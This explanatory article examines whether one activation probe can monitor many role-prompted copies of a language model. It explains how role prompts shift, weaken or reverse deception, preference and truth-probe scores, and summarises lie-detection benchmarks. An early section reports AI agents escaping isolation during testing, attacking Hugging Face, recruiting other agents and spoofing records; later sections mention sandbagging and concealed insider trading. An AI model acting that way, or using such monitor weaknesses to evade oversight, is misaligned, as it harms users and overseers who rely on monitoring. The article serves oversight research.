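# Monitoring many role-assigned copies of a language model with one activation probe

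## How can one probe watch many copies of a model?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally and turns them into a score for one property, such as whether the model is writing something deceptive. Companies that run language models usually run hundreds or thousands of instances, or copies, at once, each with its own conversation or task. Many copies start with a role prompt, which is an instruction to play a character or do a particular job. All the copies have the same weights, the numbers that are fixed by training and used in every computation the model makes, so an engineer can train one probe and attach it to all of them. The probe will run on every copy, but experiments are needed to determine whether its score means the same thing on each one.

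An incident in July 2026 showed how many copies of a model an overseer may have to watch. AI agents (copies that act through software tools as well as writing text) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and had meant to isolate them from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published that August by the evaluation group METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the malicious activity came from one unreleased model. The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI’s agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (2026) puts the share from a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 5%. Some agents worked in roles that other agents had given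 them. Redwood Research's edition of the METR report (2026) describes "recruiters" that persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments likely to ruin those agents' own tasks. The investigators had around 1,300 extremely long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made small-scale attempts to spoof the record, and succeeded in spoofing parts of it. The incident is evidence that written records are a weak basis for monitoring, but not evidence about how well a probe would have worked.

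### Copies, roles and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of steps called layers. The vectors at each layer are called activations. The three models in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) are small by current standards. Each has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers.

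Each layer makes two additions. An attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step adds the result of a computation on the token's own vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update, in more compact symbols, as:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ. Researchers call this vector the residual stream because each layer adds to it instead of replacing it, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains. At any layer, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the components so far have added, so a classifier that reads one layer has access to what the layers below it contributed. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and applies one linear map to predict the next token, so reading the stream with a linear formula is close to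 what the model itself does.

A role prompt is text, usually placed at the start of what the copy reads, and it doesn't change the model's weights. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) put their persona instructions in the user's message just before the task. Without such instructions, a chat model shows the default character it was trained to have, a helpful assistant. The role takes effect through attention, which lets each layer add information from the role prompt to the vectors of later tokens. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a function of its own context and a set of frozen weights. Copies of one model share the same weights, so apart from rounding, any difference between their activations comes from the text they read. That text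 may come from the operator, a user or another agent.

### From activations to a score

A linear probe is one line of arithmetic:

score = w·h + b

The vector h is the activation at a chosen layer and token. The vector w has as many numbers as h and gives the probe direction. The probe multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w, adds up the products, and adds the constant b. The result measures how far the activation lies along w, and b sets the zero point.

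To find w, an engineer runs examples with known labels, say honest and deceptive replies, through the model and records the activations. The simplest method, called difference of means, subtracts the average activation of the honest replies from the average activation of the deceptive ones. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with honest replies averaging (1, 0) and deceptive ones (3, 1). Then w = (2, 1). Setting b = −4.5 makes the score zero halfway between the two averages, and a new reply with activation (3, 0) scores 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, on the deceptive side.

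Logistic regression uses the same formula. It converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and repeatedly adjusts w and b to match the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes. It can separate the training examples better than a difference of means because it takes account of how the examples scatter around their averages, but it also fits accidental patterns in the training set. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a regularised version, which discourages large entries in w, and held back 10% of its questions for testing.

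The choice of layer matters too. Cintas and colleagues fed their models statements written from different political, ethical and personality standpoints, and found large differences between the activations only in the final third of the layers. But results from Lampinen and colleagues suggest that reading an earlier layer would not avoid the influence of roles, at least for true and false statements. The distortions they found (described below) appeared about a third of the way through the layers, as soon as a probe could separate true statements from false ones, and persisted through the later layers.

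A probe gives one score per token, but an overseer wants one per reply or conversation, so the token scores must be pooled. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this for Google's Gemini models. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token text score 5 and the rest score 0, the mean is only 0.05, which nearly hides the signal. The maximum is 5, but a single stray token with that score would give the same result. A moving average that gives equal weight to each new score and the previous average reaches 2.5 after one such token and almost 5 after ten in a row, so its peak is higher for a sustained signal than for a stray token. Gilg and colleagues avoided pooling by reading only the token that marks the end of a turn.

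When copies have assigned roles, the choice of which tokens to pool also matters. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues report in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that their deception probe sometimes fires when deception is only the topic. If the pool includes a role prompt about a con artist, the pooled score could be high before the copy has written anything.

Finally, the monitor needs a threshold score above which it raises a flag. Kramár and colleagues set theirs on a separate validation set by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary harmless traffic. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception. At that threshold, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies in their tests on Llama-3.3-70B, but they still judged this insufficient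 as a robust defence.

### What shared weights provide

One probe can watch many copies of a model because the copies share the same weights, so they turn text into activations in the same way. A probe trained once, on one labelled dataset, can therefore be used on every copy, though this is less certain for copies whose weights have been altered to fit their roles. The same probe would not work on a separately trained model, even one whose activation vectors have the same length, because each position in the vector would represent something different and the entries of w would multiply unrelated numbers. Running the probe also takes little extra compute because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, the model already computes the activations and only the probe's own calculation is added.

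This arrangement requires access to the model's internals, because someone has to insert the probe into the software that runs the model, at the point where the activations exist. A customer who rents a model over the internet and gets back only text cannot compute w·h, and must rely on the provider to run the probe and pass on the scores. Kramár and colleagues have access because they work at Google DeepMind and probe their own company's model, while Gilg and colleagues used Gemma and Qwen models whose weights anyone can download. An auditor can recompute the activations later by feeding a transcript back through the same weights, but only if the transcript is a true record of what the copy read and wrote, which spoofed transcripts of the kind METR found are not.

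Copies of a model share weights but can receive different inputs. An engineer trains the probe on activations from certain kinds of text, and a role prompt can push a copy's activations into a region where the training set had no examples. A probe that still works after such a change, without retraining, is said to transfer. Probes can fail to transfer even under changes that seem milder than a new role. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones.

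### Ranking and thresholds

Researchers usually summarise a probe's quality as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a deception probe, this is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If the deceptive replies score 2 and 0.5 and the honest ones score 1 and 0, the deceptive reply scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that honest replies tend to score higher than deceptive ones.

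AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks cases, but a monitor acts on a threshold. Recall at 1% false alarms is closer to what an operator needs. It is the share of real cases the monitor catches when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones. A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing at that threshold. If 20 of 1,000 honest replies score higher than every deceptive reply, and the other 980 score lower than all of them, the AUROC is 0.98, because every deceptive reply outranks 98% of the honest ones. But a threshold that flags only ten honest replies has to sit among those top 20, above every deceptive reply, so recall at 1% false alarms is zero.

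Even this stricter measure can overstate how well a probe works across roles if the threshold is reset for each role. Suppose every honest reply scores 0 and every deceptive one scores 2, so a threshold of 1 separates them perfectly. A role prompt then adds 1.5 to every score. Honest replies now score 1.5 and deceptive ones 3.5, so the ranking is unchanged and the AUROC is still 1. An operator who keeps the old threshold will flag every honest reply, but a researcher who computes recall with a new threshold for this role will report 100% and miss the problem.

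In a 2026 follow-up cited by Rose and colleagues, Das and colleagues told colluding agents that a monitor was watching them. The probes' scores stayed in largely the same order, but recall at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

### Four things a role prompt can do

Relative to the default assistant, a role prompt can leave a probe's scores alone, shift them all, weaken the signal or reverse it. In the toy example, with the threshold fixed at 1, the cases look like this:

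| Effect of the role prompt | Honest replies | Deceptive replies | Result at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | Every reply sorted correctly |
| Shift up by 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Flags every honest reply |
| Shift down by 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Misses every deceptive reply |
| Weaker signal | 0 | 0.5 | Misses every deceptive reply |
| Reversal | 2 | 0 | Flags every honest reply, misses every deceptive one |

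If a role adds the same vector r to every activation, the new score is w·(h + r) + b, so every score shifts by w·r. The shift is zero if r is at right angles to w. If d is the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one, measured while the copy plays the role, the gap between the two groups' average scores is w·d. A role weakens the probe by turning d away from w, which narrows the gap, and reverses it by turning d past a right angle to w, which makes the gap negative. A single role can both shift the scores and narrow the gap.

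In the toy numbers, a weaker signal leaves the ranking intact only because the scores within each group don't vary. If each group's scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, a gap of 2 between the group means would give an AUROC of about 0.998, and a gap of 0.5 would give 0.76. At the smaller gap, a monitor using the old threshold would catch about 16% of deceptive replies, down from 98%.

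The operator can correct a shift by collecting harmless replies from a copy in the new role, checking their scores, and moving the threshold to match. No threshold can fix a weakened signal, because the scores of honest and deceptive replies overlap. Reversal is the dangerous case because it looks the same as a shift when the operator has only harmless replies, with honest scores rising from 0 to 2 in both cases. An operator who mistakes a reversal for a shift and raises the threshold to 3 will stop the false alarms but miss every lie. To tell the two apart, the operator needs replies from that role that are known to be deceptive, and these are much harder to collect.

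Lampinen and colleagues saw most of this range in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything wrongly. The separation weakened substantially after the first exchange and reversed over the next two. They then retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included and replayed longer role-play conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one in which it ends up calling itself a god. The retrained probe still worked on general science questions but reversed again on questions about the conversation's own subject. An operator who checked it only with general knowledge questions would have missed this failure.

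A probe's scores can reverse between roles even when the probe still works. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the default assistant to predict which tasks the model prefers. Under the default, it scored harmful tasks an average of 4.52 points lower than benign ones. Under a prompt for an "evil" persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. A comparison probe that used only the text of the conversations did not show this reversal, which suggests that the change came from inside the model and not from the wording. The evil persona does tend to prefer harmful tasks, so the probe was still tracking the preference it was trained to predict. But anyone who used it as a harm detector, because harmful tasks score low under the default, would interpret the scores backwards for every copy in the evil role.

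## Does a probe trained on the default assistant work on copies in other roles?

Gilg and colleagues ran the most direct test of one probe across many roles. They trained a probe on the default assistant and applied it, unchanged, to copies with six different role prompts. In every role, its scores carried some information about which tasks the copy preferred, but they carried very little in the evil role, the one an overseer would most want to monitor. The evil role also reversed the scores of harmful and benign tasks.

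### From choices to a preference score

To train a preference probe, an engineer needs to know how much the model likes each task, and nobody can look that up. Gilg and colleagues inferred it from choices. They showed the model two tasks, had it pick one and complete it, and repeated this for many pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks, varying the order at random so that no task gained from being listed first. The pool mixed real user requests, routine instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set two values against each other. They then looked for a single number per task, its utility, that would best account for the choices. An earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula:

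P(the model picks A over B) = Φ(μA − μB)

Here μA and μB are the two utilities, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns their difference into a probability. If the utilities are equal, the model picks A half the time. If A is ahead by 1, it picks A about 84% of the time, and if A is ahead by 2, about 98%. The fitting procedure finds the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. In the earlier report, repeat runs gave almost the same utilities, with a correlation of 0.94. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step, 0 that they have no linear relation, and −1 that one falls exactly as the other rises.)

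The probe uses the usual formula, w·h + b, but it has to predict a number instead of a yes-or-no label. Gilg and colleagues therefore fitted it by ridge regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

Σ (μ − w·h − b)² + α·‖w‖²

The sum runs over the training tasks and penalises wrong predictions. The term ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared entries of w, so α sets how heavily the method penalises large entries. Gemma's activation vectors have 5,376 entries and there were only 4,000 training tasks, so without this penalty the probe could match every training utility exactly and still fail to generalise to new tasks. The researchers used another 1,000 tasks to choose α and kept 1,000 more for testing.

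The utilities come from pairs of tasks, but the probe processes one task at a time. It uses the activation at the token that closes the user's message in Gemma-3-27B, and at the last token before the reply begins in Qwen-3.5-122B.

On the default assistant, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities of unseen tasks at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. A probe could do well just by recognising topics, for example by detecting mathematics when the model likes mathematics. So the researchers left out each topic in turn, training on the others and testing on the missing one, and the correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872. They also trained a comparison probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into a vector and makes no choices. This probe did worse on both models.

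Small changes to a role moved the probe's scores in the right direction. In one experiment, the role prompt was a ten-sentence biography, and its two versions differed in one sentence, which said the character either loved or disliked a subject. In 36 of 40 cases on Gemma, switching from the dislike version to the love version raised the score for the task on that subject more than for any of the other 49 tasks.

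### Beating the assistant's own preferences

For the main test, Gilg and colleagues wanted roles whose preferences differed from the assistant's and from each other's. They tried a larger set of role prompts, grouped them by the preferences they produced, and chose six: a mathematician, a strategist who craves influence, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and Damien Kross, an evil character who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They measured each role's utilities from its own choices, then applied the assistant's probe to activations from copies playing that role.

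If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, it would give a task the same score in every role, and its scores would be a noisy copy of the assistant's utilities. Their correlation with a role's utilities should then be about the same as the correlation between the assistant's utilities and the role's, or a little closer to zero because of the noise. For the evil role, Damien Kross, that baseline is −0.146, since he tends to like what the assistant dislikes. The probe's correlation with his utilities was +0.243, and it was above the baseline in the other five roles too.

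The baseline is a reasonable comparison, but scores that never changed with the role could still exceed it. With a correlation of 0.867, about a quarter of the variation in the probe's scores is unrelated to the assistant's utilities. If that quarter happened to match the evil role's tastes, unchanging scores could reach a correlation of about +0.37. This would be an odd coincidence, and the biography experiment shows that the scores do change with the role, but the gap between −0.146 and +0.243 doesn't prove this by itself.

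Gilg and colleagues repeated the test with seven probes, one trained on the assistant and one on each of the six other roles. They applied each probe to the six roles it was not trained on. All 42 combinations gave a positive correlation and beat the baseline. The average correlation was about 0.44, roughly half the assistant probe's correlation on the assistant itself.

How well a probe transferred from one role to another was a poor guide to how well transfer worked in the opposite direction. The median difference between the two directions was 0.19, and for the evil role and the mathematician it was 0.45. The contrarian's probe transferred best despite being the least accurate on its own role, and the slacker's transferred worst despite being the most accurate. An engineer therefore can't choose a good training role by checking how well the probe works on that role.

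The probes were also strongly biased towards the role they were trained on. In the 30 combinations that left out the assistant, their scores had an average correlation of 0.43 with the preferences of the copy under test, but 0.67 with those of the training role. Training on several roles reduced the problem. With the number of training tasks held at 2,000, the average correlation on an unseen role rose from 0.49 with one training role to 0.71 with four.

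The result for the evil role looks fragile as well. The earlier report describes a sadist with the same name and much the same prompt, but the assistant probe's scores had a correlation of −0.16 with that role's utilities, about what the baseline would predict. That version used activations from a neighbouring token and layer and a different sample of tasks, any of which might explain the change. A probe trained on a milder villain did much better on the sadist, with a correlation of 0.68. An abstract by Gilg and colleagues on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes the preference representation as "largely shared across personas", but the full paper claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits the numbers better.

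### How weak is 0.243?

At a correlation of 0.243, the scores account for about 6% of the variation in the evil role's utilities. Suppose an operator wants an alarm to flag the tasks in the top tenth of a copy's preferences and sets the threshold so that it flags 1% of the other tasks. If scores and utilities followed a joint normal distribution, a probe with a correlation of 0.867 would catch about 39% of the top tenth, and one with a correlation of 0.243 would catch about 3%. Flagging tasks at random would catch 1%.

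Gilg and colleagues were studying whether different roles reuse some of the same internal representation of preference, not building a monitor. For that question, a small positive correlation is informative when the baseline is negative, but it is far too small to rely on for oversight.

A probe may transfer at all because a copy in a role keeps part of the default assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) studied a small model, Gemma-3-4B, with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector into a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. Copies playing any of four assigned roles kept much of a core of features associated with the assistant, and added features for immersion in a character and for the particular role. Characters in stories the model wrote lacked this core. A probe that relied on the core would transfer in part. This is a conjecture, and one result counts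 against a simple version of it. Gilg and colleagues checked whether their probes' leftover bias pointed towards the assistant, and found that it leaned slightly more towards the mathematician than towards the assistant, and about as much towards Aura and the strategist.

### The same score can mean opposite things

To test how the probe scores harm, Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each as a benign request on the same topic. They inserted a prewritten reply that carried out each request and recorded the probe's score at the end of the reply. On Gemma, the average gap between harmful and benign scores went from −4.52 under the default assistant to +1.15 under the evil prompt.

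The text encoder shows how much of this change can be detected from the words alone. Its gap moved in the same direction, from −3.23 to −1.01, but didn't cross zero. The encoder is an imperfect control, because its probe did reverse in another test, where the prompt told the model to lie and the probe had to separate true statements from false ones. Aura's prompt narrowed the gap between harmful and benign tasks without reversing it, so a role prompt alone is not enough to reverse the scores.

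The clean reversal occurred only on Gemma at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and at both points on Qwen, the evil prompt shrank the gap but did not reverse it. An operator who tested the probe at one token and deployed it at another could therefore be wrong about whether a role prompt will reverse the score or only weaken it.

The probe also separated true statements from false ones, although it wasn't trained to. On Gemma, true statements scored 1.9 standard deviations above false ones under the default assistant, but 1.84 below them when the prompt described a compulsive liar. The lying prompts had smaller effects on Qwen.

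A probe's score could track the model's preferences even if the probe's direction had no effect on its choices. To test for an effect, the researchers steered the model by adding the direction to the activations of one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. On Gemma under the default assistant, this moved the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 1% at one extreme of steering to about 99% at the other. Averaged over the six roles, the range was about 5% to 95%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The direction learned from the assistant can therefore control the choices of a copy in any of these roles, including the evil one. In open-ended conversation, a language-model judge rated the evil role as more evil under the same steering, while the assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale.

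Despite these results, a copy's choices could change in ways that an overseer using the probe wouldn't detect. In a pilot on Qwen with ten pairs of tasks, steering moved the choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma, although the probe predicted preferences slightly better on Qwen. When the researchers removed the direction from Gemma's activations, 98–99% of its choices stayed the same, so the model doesn't need the direction to make most choices, even though steering along it can change them.

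Gilg and colleagues write that what their probe direction encodes "shifts with the active persona", and they present this as a warning for white-box safety methods, which monitor a model through its internals. Anyone training a deception probe must use examples from some set of roles, and a deployed copy may deceive in a role far outside that set. The study's evidence for transfer across roles also comes mostly from roles set by a prompt, and transfer was close to zero on a Qwen copy that the team had fine-tuned into a sadist.

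### Traits under different prompts

An overseer may care more about a copy's character than about which tasks it prefers. A persona vector is a difference-of-means probe for a character trait. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues built these vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). They used system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) to encourage or discourage each trait, which gave them replies with and without it. They then monitored the model by measuring how far the activation at the last token of a new prompt lay along each vector, before the model began to reply.

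This projection correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with a language-model judge's rating of how strongly the reply showed a trait, across prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it. Most of the correlation came from differences between types of prompt, and it was weaker among replies to prompts of the same type.

The projection and the judge's rating can be highly correlated across all copies but uncorrelated within each type. Suppose half the copies have a prompt that encourages a trait and half have one that discourages it, and the encouraged copies average 2 points higher on both measures. Suppose also that within each half the two measures vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall correlation is then 0.8, but the projection can't predict which copies within either half show more of the trait.

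That matters because an operator who wrote the role prompts already knows which copies have instructions to flatter. The operator needs to know which of 200 copies with the same prompt behaves worse than the others, and persona vectors are weaker at this. The preference probe's figure of 0.243 comes from the harder kind of test, which compares different tasks under one fixed role prompt, so differences between prompts can't raise it.

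Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested persona vectors on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. They were building a tool that would show people how a chatbot was likely to behave before they talked to it. For each of eight traits, a language model wrote 25 system prompts that called for the trait at levels from 1 to 5. The researchers then checked how closely the projections followed those levels. They report R², the share of variation that a straight line accounts for:

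| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56–0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

Sycophancy and hallucination, the traits that matter most for honesty, are among the three with weaker fits. Karny and colleagues suggest that hallucination is hard to produce on demand, and that a model's safety training may make examples of unsafe traits harder to collect. Toxicity still fit well, even though it is an unsafe trait.

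These figures probably overstate how well the probe would work. They compare the projection with the requested level of the trait, not with how the chatbot then behaves. The researchers also chose the layer with the best average fit on these same prompts. They noticed that shorter prompts produced larger scores even when the content was equivalent, and that scores were unreliable unless the prompt used complete, properly punctuated sentences. If role prompts vary in length, some copies will score closer to the alarm threshold just because their prompts are shorter.

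A trait vector may also fail to detect the opposite of its trait. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B and had the model play six simple economic games, including one in which it received $100 and decided how much to give another player. Prompts that encouraged generosity raised both the projection and the judge's altruism ratings, but copies with selfish prompts looked much like copies with no prompt. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may already be selfish by default, or that selfishness may lie along a different direction from altruism. Either way, an operator could not easily use low altruism scores to tell selfish copies from ordinary ones.

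Sun and Zhang's steering experiments also raise a doubt about the judge's ratings used to build and test these vectors. When they steered the model towards altruism in a game about making amends, the judge's ratings tripled, but the amount the model offered rose by only half. In several games, steering towards forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving but act less so. In one, it talked about rebuilding trust but sent the other player a cautious $30. A vector validated against such ratings may partly measure how a copy talks rather than how it acts. Sun and Zhang used one small model and one judge, so it isn't clear how common this is.

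### Truth in the course of a conversation

A copy can take on a role during a conversation, without any role prompt. Lampinen and colleagues found that after a role-play conversation, the scores from their probe for true and false answers matched what the role would assert. The scores reversed on questions about the conversation's subject, but the probe still worked on general science questions. The model's own answers changed in the same way. Gemma 3 answered 77.8% of the questions about that subject correctly before a conversation in which it ends up calling itself a god, and none correctly afterwards. Its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

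Assigned roles are a serious problem for a probe used as a lie detector. If a copy makes a false claim that fits its role, the probe may score the claim as true, because the model's activations resemble those for true statements in the probe's training data. Lampinen and colleagues say that even a probe trained to withstand the opposite-day prompt would misclassify such claims.

The reversal can come and go within one conversation. The researchers used a language model to help write a dialogue in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the scores for questions about consciousness swung back and forth as the model alternated between the two sides. An operator couldn't correct for this by giving each copy its own setting, because the right correction changes from one message to the next. The researchers also extended the other role-play with an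 exchange in which the user asks the model to review its behaviour and it criticises its earlier answers. This moved the scores back towards the truth, but they didn't fully recover. The probe also became worse at separating true from false answers to general questions, which the researchers hadn't expected.

The effect was similar whether the model had written the conversation itself or the researchers had pasted in someone else's. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the truth scores for questions about it hardly changed. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the change comes from playing a part, and that odd claims in the context are not enough.

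Larger models may be more affected. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma showed the strongest reversals, the 12-billion one somewhat weaker ones, and the 4-billion one little reliable change. Three models from one family are too few to establish a trend, and the smallest may have changed less only because it was worse at following the conversation. Still, a successful transfer test on a small model is weak evidence about a large one. This applies to *Many Are My Names*, which used the 4-billion model.

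*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Models given the roles of historical figures through prompts and examples answered in character, but the scores from truth probes on their activations changed little. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Lampinen and colleagues also found that truth scores for general knowledge held up, and the reversals they saw came in long conversations, on questions about the conversation's own subject. They tested only a few conversations, so it is hard to say how often reversals would occur in ordinary deployment.

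### Which of the four effects appeared

| Study | Property | Effect of the role |
|---|---|---|
| Gilg and colleagues | Preference for tasks | Weaker signal in every role, weakest in the evil one |
| Gilg and colleagues | Harm, inferred from the preference score | Reversal on Gemma after the reply; weaker signal at the end of the user's message and on Qwen |
| Chen and colleagues | Evil, sycophancy, hallucination | Shift between types of prompt, mostly in line with the trait |
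| Karny and colleagues | Eight traits | Shift in line with the requested trait, plus one caused by prompt length |
| Sun and Zhang | Altruism | Shift under generous prompts, almost none under selfish ones |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Truth | Little effect on general questions, reversal on the subject of the role-play |
| *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* | Truth | Little effect |

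An operator wants trait scores to shift when a role prompt changes the trait itself. A shift in preference or truth scores would be an error, but the main measures in these studies can't detect it. Adding the same constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. The constant also cancels out when Gilg and colleagues subtract benign scores from harmful ones, and when Lampinen and colleagues subtract a false answer's score from that of the true answer to the same question. Lampinen and colleagues also plotted true and false answers separately, and in the conversation about consciousness both had moved somewhat towards the "false" side, on top of the reversal. Gilg and colleagues fitted each role's utilities on a separate scale, so a utility of 2 for the mathematician and 2 for the slacker aren't necessarily equivalent. The published correlations therefore don't show where to set a threshold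 in a new role.

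## How well do deception and sycophancy probes carry over to new roles and new kinds of lie?

Research on detecting lies from activations usually starts from the deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They trained two versions on Llama-3.3-70B. For the instruction-pair probe, they ran true scientific statements through the model twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after one to be dishonest. The probe couldn't separate the two cases by the statement's wording, which was the same both times, but it could have learned to detect the instruction. For the role-play probe, they used short scenarios in which a character has a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

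Further tests for deception used more realistic settings: a simulated trader that hides its use of inside information, a model that deliberately does badly on a test (sandbagging), and a separate set of role-play dialogues. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The 95–99% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate and the false alarms on honest text about deception both came from these tests.

In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the instruction-pair probe and could reproduce its published recall only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of all tokens in those replies exceed. When the researchers set the threshold using reply scores, recall fell to 73.2%.

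The two thresholds can differ when short replies score high. Suppose 98 of 100 harmless replies have 200 tokens each, with every token scoring 0, and the other two have five tokens each, with every token scoring 3. Only ten of the 19,610 tokens score above 0, so a threshold set over tokens is 0, and the monitor flags 2% of the harmless replies instead of 1%. A threshold set over replies has to be 3, so the monitor misses any deceptive reply whose average score is below 3.

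The method does work on other models when a prompt encourages them to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained a new probe for each of 31 open models and tested it on about 5,000 answers to trivia questions. They used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, for example through pressure, role-play or a direct order. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged) was 0.84, and the probes tended to do better on more capable models.

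### Roles that contradict the facts

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested such probes under assigned roles, using prompts for 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation. They asked three models nearly 1,500 yes/no questions, once as the default assistant and once in a role, and kept only the questions that the assistant got right and the character got wrong. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say. This definition is debatable because a copy that follows a flat-earther prompt isn't deceiving the operator who wrote the prompt, though its answers could still mislead a user.

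The instruction-pair probe scored an AUROC of 0.862 on Llama-3.3-70B, and the role-play probe 0.941, when each answer stayed under the prompt that had produced it. But every false answer came from a role and every true one from the default assistant, so a probe that only detected role prompts would also have scored well. The researchers then placed both answers after the same role prompt, so that the prompt no longer differed between them. The instruction-pair probe fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing, and the role-play probe to 0.819. Many probes failed in the same way on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, often more severely. The second test is somewhat artificial, because a copy playing a flat-earther wouldn't normally write the true answer that the researchers inserted.

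The choice of training data made a large difference. A probe of Cundy and Gleave's design, trained on honest and dishonest replies to identical prompts, scored 0.906 on the first test and 0.901 on the second. Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe scored 0.980 and 0.976. They trained it on simple facts and included questions with instructions to answer incorrectly, so the model had to disobey to answer truthfully.

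In another test, the prompt described a character who privately believes that 7 times 6 is 13 but left the copy free to agree or disagree. A probe that tracked the character's belief would rank the false answer as the honest one. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.747 and the role-play probe 0.640, so both ranked the true answer as the honest one more often than the false answer, but neither did so reliably.

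Each score is an average of AUROCs computed separately for the 15 roles, so even the best probe's score doesn't show whether one threshold would work for every copy.

### Other kinds of lie

One researcher's small replication suggests that a deception probe can depend heavily on its training data. The researcher trained probes on each of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' three test sets and tested them on the other two, using five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the same set but 0.468 across sets. In all five models, probes trained on role-play tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than sandbagging ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. This is minor evidence, because the small models were reading replies that the 70B model had written. The sets also differ in format, with free dialogue for role-play and multiple-choice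 answers for sandbagging, so the probes may have learned the format.

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published Liars' Bench in 2025 to test lie detectors more broadly. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers, written by four open models and divided into seven datasets. To count as a lie, a statement must contradict what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. Two datasets use copies fine-tuned to lie. The table lists the other five, partly following the descriptions in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026). The AUROCs are for the benchmark's instruction-pair probe on Llama-3.3-70B, as quoted in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026).

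| Dataset | What the model lies about | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Itself, for example whether it is human, when told to convince the user | 1.00 |
| Instructed deception | Facts, when told to lie | 0.95 |
| Insider trading | Its conduct as a trader | 0.93 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Hazardous multiple-choice questions, by picking an answer it believes is wrong | 0.41 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 |

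The probe worked well on the three datasets where the prompt encourages the lie. It failed on the two where the model lies without encouragement, apparently to avoid helping with something harmful. An overseer most needs a probe for lies the prompt doesn't encourage, because an operator who wrote a prompt asking for deception already knows about it.

### Building a detector from roles

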